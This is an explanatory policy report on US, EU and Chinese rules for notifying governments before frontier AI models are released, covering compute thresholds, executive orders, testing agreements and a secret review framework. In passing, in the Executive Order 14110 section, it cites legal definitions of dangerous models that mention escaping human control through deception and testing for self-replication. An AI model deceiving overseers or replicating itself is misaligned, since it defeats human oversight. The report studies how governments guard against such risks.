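# Notifying government before advanced AI is released: the United States compared with Europe, China and other jurisdictions

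## What pre-notification means, and how it differs from publication, testing and approval

Pre-notification means telling a government body about an AI model before its release, whether or not the government may then object. The European Union requires notice of models trained above a certain scale, and China requires an assessment and a filing before a generative AI service opens to the public. The United States has no general federal notice requirement, but the federal government runs a voluntary review, and a few states require developers to publish documents and report incidents. In public debate, people tend to call all of these duties "notification" or "licensing", although a developer may have one duty without the others.

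### Frontier models and training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, computers run the model on large amounts of data and adjust these numbers. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Because that definition of a frontier model is too loose for a statute, lawmakers usually use a numerical threshold instead. US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the EU AI Act uses 10^25 for a similar purpose.

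Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations and a little over five weeks to reach 10^25. Real runs on those chips take longer because chips seldom work at their rated speed.

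There is disagreement about which stages of development should count towards a model's training compute. After the main training run, known as pre-training, developers improve the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They report that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Other firms also fine-tune the same model many times, so including fine-tuning would mean a new report for each version. A recital of the EU AI Act includes both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their percentages also date from 2024, and the case for excluding the later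 stages weakens as developers devote more compute to them.

### From training to release

Before releasing a finished model to the public, a developer usually has its own staff use it for research or programming while nobody outside has access. This internal use can last as long as the developer likes.

In a partner preview, selected outside organisations get the model early. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes OpenAI's two-week gated release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. Public access opens the model to customers generally, through an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can still restrict, change or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall the copies.

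Many legal duties apply to "deployment", which generally means making a model available to people outside the developer and so excludes internal use. Each law defines the term differently, however, and a preview for partners may count under one law but not another. Late notice matters more for open-weight releases than for hosted models. An authority that learns of a hosted model a week after launch can still ask the developer to change it, but the developer cannot recall open weights that others have already downloaded.

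### Five duties that are easy to confuse

The duties differ most clearly in when they leave a developer free to release.

| Duty | What the developer must do | When it may release the model |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Put a document about the model where anyone can read it | Once the document is out |
| Notification | Tell a named authority about the model | Once it has sent the notice |
| Access for testing | Let the authority's experts run the model themselves | At any time, unless another duty holds it back |
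| Waiting | Hold the release for a fixed period | When the period ends, if nobody has lawfully stopped it |
| Approval | Obtain the authority's consent | Only after the authority agrees |

Publication and notification may cover the same facts, but they have different readers. A developer can give a regulator details of security weaknesses or trade secrets that it could not safely publish. Publication lets outside researchers and customers check a claim that a regulator might ignore. In both cases, the authority learns only what the developer chose or had to write down. Testing access lets the authority learn more, because its own experts can try the model and compare the results with the developer's account.

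A waiting period and an approval rule both delay the release of a finished model, but they differ in what happens if the authority does nothing. When a waiting period ends, the developer may release the model unless the authority has acted to extend the period or ban the release. Under an approval rule, the developer has to persuade the authority to approve the model and can't release it until then, however long that takes. An understaffed authority therefore lets models through under a waiting period but holds them up under an approval rule.

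Governments can combine these duties, and practice can diverge from the legal text. If developers wait for approval that no law requires, because they expect trouble otherwise, the result is de facto licensing.

### The parts of a notification rule

Any notification rule has five parts, and two rules that share the name can differ in every one of them:

- the trigger, which is the fact that brings a model under the rule, such as an amount of compute, a dangerous capability or a number of users;
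- the moment at which the notice falls due, which may come before training, before internal use, before deployment or some days after a model crosses a threshold;
- the content, from a name and a date up to full test results;
- the recipient, and the other bodies with which it may share the notice;
- what the recipient may do, from filing the notice away to refusing the release.

Two American schemes from outside AI show the parts at work. One covers company mergers and the other covers food ingredients.

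### Mergers: compulsory notice and a wait

Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976 so that the antitrust agencies could review large mergers before they happened. Whether a deal must be notified depends mainly on its size, and the basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to PolicyRisk's *HSR Act*. The *Hart-Scott-Rodino Act* forbids a covered acquisition until the parties have filed and the waiting period has expired, which is why The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026) classes the regime as "mandatory and suspensory".

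In the merger review process described by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the buyer and seller file with both the FTC and the Department of Justice, and one of the two agencies takes the case. The parties then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy. The agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or send a "second request" for documents and data. A second request extends the wait until both companies have substantially complied, and typically for another 30 days after that. The agency may then close the investigation, negotiate changes to the deal, or ask a federal court for an injunction. Without a court order, the parties can complete the merger when the waiting period ends.

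Most deals pass with little friction. The FTC counted 2,006 notified transactions in fiscal year 2025, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green puts the second requests at 41, or about 2.1 per cent. The two agencies took 18 enforcement actions that year. One of the FTC's eight concerned a deal that nobody had reported under the Act. The notice gives the agencies time and information, but the grounds for stopping a merger come from antitrust law, which applies with or without a filing. A notice-and-wait rule for AI models would also need a legal standard for harm, because without one the authority would have no grounds to go to court when the waiting period ended.

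The required content of a notice can be challenged in court. The agencies introduced a new form in February 2025, and a federal district court struck it down a year later. An appeals court refused to stay that ruling in March 2026, and since then the agencies have again accepted filings on the old form, according to the FTC's programme page.

### Food ingredients: notice by choice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new food additive before anyone sells it, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. Congress created this "generally recognised as safe" (GRAS) exception in 1958 with ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies.

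A company that has reached this conclusion may notify the FDA but is not required to. According to the FDA's *About the GRAS Notification Program* (2016), the agency generally gives one of three answers: it has no questions about the basis for the company's conclusion, the notice does not provide a sufficient basis, or it has stopped its evaluation at the company's request. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *What FDA will do with a GRAS notice*, gives the agency 180 days to respond and another 90 if needed. This is longer than the initial waiting period in merger law, but the company can sell the ingredient while the FDA reviews the notice.

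GAO's *Food Safety*, a 2010 report by the audit office of Congress, identified the main weakness, which was that the FDA reviewed only the decisions companies chose to submit and generally had no information about the rest. GAO recommended requiring companies to supply at least basic facts, such as the substance's identity and uses, but the FDA declined in 2016.

*What additives are in your food?* (Kim, 2026) describes a case in which this mattered. In 2022 an outbreak of illness put 133 people in hospital, and investigators eventually linked it to products containing tara flour. The FDA had received no notice about the flour, so it had no occasion to examine it before the outbreak. It later found that the flour did not meet the GRAS standard. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told Kim that a notice might have contained some signal of the problem. Nobody can know whether it would have,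 and a notice that gave only the company's own favourable view might have changed nothing.

In August 2026 the FDA proposed making notices compulsory in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), which is open for comment until 9 December. Companies would still not have to wait for an answer. Kim reports that a company that skipped the notice would not automatically lose the right to sell, though the FDA would consider the omission when choosing which substances to review after they reach the market. Lurie doubts that "mandatory" is the right word for a duty with so little to enforce it. Patricia Zettler, a law professor and former FDA lawyer, pointed out that the agency can do only what Congress has authorised, and Congress has not authorised a formal approval process for these substances.

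The food scheme shows two ways notification can fail. When it is voluntary, the authority knows least about the companies that preferred not to notify. Those companies may still not notify when it is compulsory if the penalty for not notifying is small. Merger law avoids both problems because the parties cannot lawfully close a covered deal without filing.

### Compute as the trigger

A merger's price is a convenient trigger for notification, but an AI model has no price when its training ends, and several governments have settled on training compute instead. Heim and Koessler give practical reasons for using compute. A developer can calculate the total from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use, and can estimate it before training starts. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost. At optimistic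 2024 rental prices, chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, so thresholds at these levels exclude most universities and small firms. With a given training method, a compute threshold is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it gets a weaker model.

Compute is linked to danger only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Each of these correlations has exceptions, and risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy". A compute threshold will include some harmless models and miss some harmful ones.

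The threshold also becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. This range is too wide to predict when a given threshold will become outdated, but even the slowest estimate implies that a fixed threshold won't stay useful for long.

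Developers can also make a model more capable without adding training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified for keeping a frontier-level model under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using far more compute to produce each answer (inference compute). None of the threshold regimes the paper compares attaches a duty to inference compute.

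Hooker, a critic quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler answer that this misunderstands the purpose of thresholds. They want compute to serve as an initial filter, with the burden of each duty matched to the quality of the measure. A crude measure can justify a light duty, such as notice or a round of tests, while more burdensome restrictions should wait for evidence about what the model can do. This answer works well for models above the threshold, where a false alarm leads to some paperwork and testing, but less well for those below it. The authority receives no notice of those models, which puts it in the same position as the FDA with an ingredient that nobody reported.

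Better measures of risk tend to become available late. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as a closer indicator of risk than compute, but evaluators can test capability only once a model exists, and users can be counted only after deployment. De Mooy would keep a public screen and add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for material changes after training, consideration of how the model is released, and a power to update the criteria. Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if models above it turned out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brought in so many small developers that oversight became a burden on everyone.

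## Reporting training runs to Washington, 2023 to 2025

For about a year, the United States had a general federal duty to report frontier AI development. President Biden ordered it in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The duty covered the training and security of models but gave the government no say over when developers released them.

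### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The requirement would also cover anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model that could also do serious harm. The full definition, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023), requires broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological,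 radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if its developer adds safeguards.

A company can't know before training whether its model will fit that description, so the order also required the Secretary to set technical conditions. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

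For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. A thousand A100 chips running at their rated speed would pass it in under four days. Renting them would cost about $70,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used, so the lower threshold could cover university laboratories and small biotechnology firms that the general one left out.

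The cluster threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast internal links. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A cluster a tenth as large would need about four months. Its owner would not have had to report it, but the developer would still have had to report the model trained on it.

A developer's reports had to cover:

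- current and planned training, including the physical and cyber security protecting it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require them to run such tests.

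### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed replacing this one-time survey with regular reports. The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

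A company would have started the process by emailing the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, so one due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October.

The bureau would then send questions on the order's three subjects and on anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that had reported once and had nothing further to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

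The proposal changed some of the order's interim terms:

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters: capacity | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
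| Clusters: location and links | One data centre, links above 100 gigabits a second | No single-site condition, links above 300 gigabits a second |

The order referred to a "model", which can be read as counting all the compute that went into it, including later fine-tuning. The proposal referred instead to a "training run", so it could have missed a model whose developer reached the same total in several steps. It did not explain how to treat such models.

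According to the Federal Register notice, between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 firms. That is little work for a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run. But the estimate does not account for the risk of a leak. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

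Some supporters thought the proposal too modest. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked in its submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), for broader quarterly reports that would give a more accurate picture of red-teaming and safety practice. It also wanted a register of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for workers at the companies. Both would have let the government check reports that otherwise came only from the firms.

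### Notice of training, without power over release

Releasing a model triggered no obligations under the order or the proposed rule. A developer had to report its training plans and answer questions about them, but could then release the finished model at any time. Section 4.2 set no waiting period like the one for mergers and no safety standard, and it gave the Secretary no power to delay or refuse a release.

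Under the quarterly timetable, a company could even have reported a training run after releasing the model. Suppose a company decided on 20 April to begin a ten-week run on 1 May. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, after the run had finished. If the bureau sent its questions that day, the answers would be due in mid-August, when the model might have been public for a month. Most runs of this size take longer to plan, and the six-month look-ahead would have covered many of them before they began. Even then, the bureau would have learned only that a company planned a run. Test results on the finished model could come only later, and their due date did not depend on the launch date.

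Attaching the duty to training rather than deployment had two advantages. The government would learn about models that developers used internally and never released, and it could ask how well developers were protecting the weights while theft was still preventable.

During the same period, developers had to report their own test results to the government but could choose whether to let federal experts test their models before release. The US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed voluntary testing agreements with leading AI companies in 2024. It had completed pre-deployment testing of one new model by that autumn, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

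### Why the legal basis was disputed

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it generally needs support from a statute to impose duties on private companies. For the reporting duty, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to help the president secure supplies for national defence. An opinion article in The Hill pointed out that presidents had mostly used the law to have government orders filled first or to offer manufacturers loans and purchase commitments.

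Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that section 4.2 relied on the Act's information-gathering power in Title VII rather than its main power of compulsion in Title I. The information-gathering power lets the president require reports and records from any person as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

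Critics attacked this basis on several grounds. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that there was no national emergency on AI. That is a fair political complaint about using a wartime law, but the passages Commerce quoted about information do not require an emergency. Another part of section 4.2, which told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models, did depend on one. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015.

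The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, argued in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that nobody had yet proved AI vital to national defence. This was hard to maintain even then, because the bureau could point to AI in military aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, and the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security.

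Neil Chilson raised a harder problem at a House hearing in March 2024. As The Washington Times (2024) reported, he argued that the president lacked the authority to impose these obligations on private companies, and that the order would let the government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, the Act's purpose. The order's breadth helped his case. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, traced the order to wider worries about "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, which have little to do with whether factories can supply the armed forces.

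The bureau responded by presenting its questions as a study of the defence industry. It said the government needed to know how many companies could build these models and whether to encourage more development. It argued that the armed forces could not depend on models that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable, and that the government might have to invest in countermeasures if tests showed that a model could help someone make a weapon. *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), published in the law firm Covington's Inside Government Contracts, interpreted this reasoning as a sign that the government was intent on acquiring and deploying AI quickly, and also as a practical response to the limits of the Act.

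The argument is strong for questions about reliability and the security of model weights. It is weaker for general monitoring of dangerous capabilities, although the statute gives the president wide discretion over what information is necessary. The revocation left the dispute unresolved. Even if the bureau was right, its power under the statute to collect information for industrial studies would not have allowed it to block a product's release.

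Biden's use of the Act still has some weight as a legal precedent. Lawfare discussed it again when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic. The precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but it did not make every demand under the Act lawful.

### What companies reported, and how the duty ended

In January 2024, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said the survey required companies to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety results. Her remarks appear in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. Taken literally, her description covered far more than the order, whose general threshold excluded nearly every language model of the time.

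Companies did send reports. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, states that developers had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The Commerce Department said the same in almost identical words, so its statement adds little confirmation. Neither document names a company, gives the number of reports or identifies a model. The Defense Production Act bars publication of such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how complete the reports were or whether any official acted on them.

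It is also unclear which models the test results covered. In September 2024, Commerce believed that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and the low end of its estimate of the number of firms covered was zero. The most likely explanation is that Commerce surveyed companies because of what they were planning, and that some of them reported tests on existing models below the threshold.

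Trump's Executive Order 14148 rescinded Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and so removed the basis for the reporting duty. The proposed rule had never taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024, two months before the revocation.

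It is less certain whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal. The proposal does not appear among the department's entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, a list by OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, of actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025. This suggests that Commerce left it unfinished, but the evidence is weak because the list might not include withdrawals of rules that never took effect. The difference matters little to developers, since a proposed rule is not binding.

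Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could send out a similar survey without a new statute, provided the Act was still in force. According to Lawfare, the Act's most recent extension runs only through September 2026. Trump's 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, instead relies on developers to volunteer for federal review.

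## Voluntary federal review before release

The federal government learns about unreleased models in two main ways. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with five large developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate review for models with strong hacking abilities. Both depend on the developer's consent. In September 2026 six companies also signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and audits.

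### The testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements on 29 August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*. The institute planned to study with the companies how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

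CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The emphasis had moved from safety in general to national security, as the title of NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* indicates.

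Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version will usually refuse to help plan a cyberattack, so testing it mostly measures how well the refusals work. Without the safeguards, evaluators can see what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole the weights. Experts from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

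By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST counted evaluations rather than models, and the agreements also cover assessments after deployment, so the number of models tested before release may be smaller. NIST did not break the total down by company or date.

Handing over an unreleased model reveals that it exists, so the agreements also work as a form of notification, but only for the companies that signed them. NIST's two announcements mention no minimum testing period and no power for CAISI to hold back a release.

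### The draft that Trump rejected

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, traces the executive order to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The center is a left-leaning think tank that criticizes the order. The White House prepared a draft for Trump to sign on 21 May, but he rejected it hours beforehand.

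There are two accounts of why. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump said he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Both could be true, since Sacks may have persuaded Trump to take this view.

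The main change in the signed order was to shorten the government's early access. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and Trump settled on 30. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, supports the cut on the ground that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. A company that volunteered for a 90-day review might see a competitor release a better model before it ended.

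The other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the technology industry. He thought the two versions were practically the same and that companies still had reason to fear a voluntary system would become mandatory.

### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

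The review is in section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set a 60-day deadline for three lead officials: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST.

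The order gave the leading role to security agencies and the Treasury. Section 3 does not mention CAISI, which NIST had described a month earlier as the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. The order did not specify how the two arrangements relate.

Clause (a) requires a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

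The trigger is cyber capability alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, whereas Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered both dangers. CAISI may still test such a model for other national security risks if the developer has an agreement and offers the model.

Developers will find it harder to predict whether a model is covered under a capability test than under a compute threshold. A company can't run a classified benchmark by itself, so it may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

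Clause (b)(i) lets developers make the first contact with the agencies while a model is still under development. The order sets no deadline for doing so and no penalty for failing to. If a developer doesn't come forward, the agencies could in principle still test its model, because clause (a) isn't limited to volunteers, but only once the model was on the market. The voluntary scheme for food ingredients has the same weakness.

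Under clause (b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release. CBS News, for example, described access "up to 30 days before releasing them".

The difference can give the government weeks of extra access before the public launch. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. Under the order, the government could have access from 1 September, 44 days before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, access would begin on 15 September.

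Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still be within the wording. The order does not fix the length of the partner stage, and it gives no starting point for a developer that skips that stage and releases directly to the public. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure.

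**Trusted partners.** Under clause (b)(iii), developers and the government choose together which organisations get early access, to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order tells CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. If a model is very good at finding such vulnerabilities, the people who defend these systems benefit from having it before attackers do.

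Early access is also commercially valuable, so the choice of partners matters to companies that are left out. De Mooy estimated that roughly 100 organisations had access in August 2026 and found no published criteria for choosing them.

Clause (c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot rely on section 3 to make a developer wait for its consent.

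The protection in clause (c) covers only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force two Anthropic models off the public market. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials asked for a 31st day, a developer could refuse, but it could not sue to enforce the order's limit.

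Section 3 offers access for testing, with no compulsory notice, waiting period or approval. The order sets no safety standard that a model must pass and has no provision for poor test results.

The LessWrong commentary nevertheless called the order a mandatory licensing requirement in practice. The Center for American Progress also regards the arrangement as licensing, but it relies less on the order's wording than on how the government treated Anthropic and how OpenAI then delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

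### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House arranged to brief companies on 4 August.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified, and that the White House has also kept the framework document from the public, although it is unclassified. Officials intended to give the criteria only to developers and researchers who needed them for their work, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on reporting by the American outlet Axios.

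Reports differ on how much the leading companies knew before the briefing. tportal reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Most likely, some of them had seen a draft but not the final version.

The White House previewed the framework to a selected group of companies and generally left out small and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the administration was working with many more firms than the three best-known laboratories, but did not name them.

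Little is known about how the framework works in practice:

- Semafor expected it to mirror the evaluations of advanced models that were already under way.
- Politico's sources, cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, expected it to cover only the most capable American products and to exempt cheaper AI software.
- Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News.

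The first two points are forecasts by people outside the government or by unnamed sources, and the final text may differ. If the exemption is real, most small developers have nothing to submit, but they cannot confirm this without seeing the document. A small company with an unusually capable hacking model would be the least sure whether it is exempt.

Outsiders can therefore learn of a review only if someone chooses to mention it. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". He did not say how long the government had the model, what the tests found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

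CAISI's published assessments might have filled some of this gap. But days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. De Mooy relays this report without naming its source, so it is less certain than the order's terms. If it is correct, the public lost a source of test results just as the government was expanding its reviews.

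### Demands for publication

Several senators wrote to the administration over the summer asking for information about the framework. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy.

Within a week, a wider group of more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. They argued that secrecy favours the largest laboratories, which have been briefed on the rules, over competitors that have not.

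The White House had still not published the document a month later. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported another request on 6 October. The following week Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters particularly to Britain, because its AI institute also tests American models before release.

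The administration has given few reasons for its position. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified, which restates the decision without justifying it. CBS News repeatedly asked the White House for comment and got no reply.

A Semafor columnist made a fuller case for secrecy, arguing that the real use of the review is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyber defence and offensive operations, and any government would want to keep it private. He also thought that critics expected too much, because nobody, including the government, yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

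Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* instead treats a government evaluation as a second opinion on the developer's claims. It argues that this opinion is worth little unless the public can judge who gave it and by what standard. The article accepts that some test details should stay classified because attackers could use them, but it sees no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

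The order's text fits the columnist's view of the purpose better. Section 3 is about measuring cyber capabilities and helping selected defenders, and it does not task the agencies with reassuring the public that a model is safe. But this argument justifies secrecy only for the tests and their findings, not for when the 30 days begin, what happens when they end or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. The White House's decision not to classify the framework suggests these procedures are not especially sensitive.

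De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published the technical thresholds that bring a product under control, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes that the agencies publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and the outcomes. She also proposes that they give developers written reasons and a right of appeal, and allow release when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

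Secrecy also makes favouritism harder for outsiders to detect, because there is no public list of partners. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration giving its own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the other party. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

### The White House accord

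On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord is one page long, and Trump described its approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

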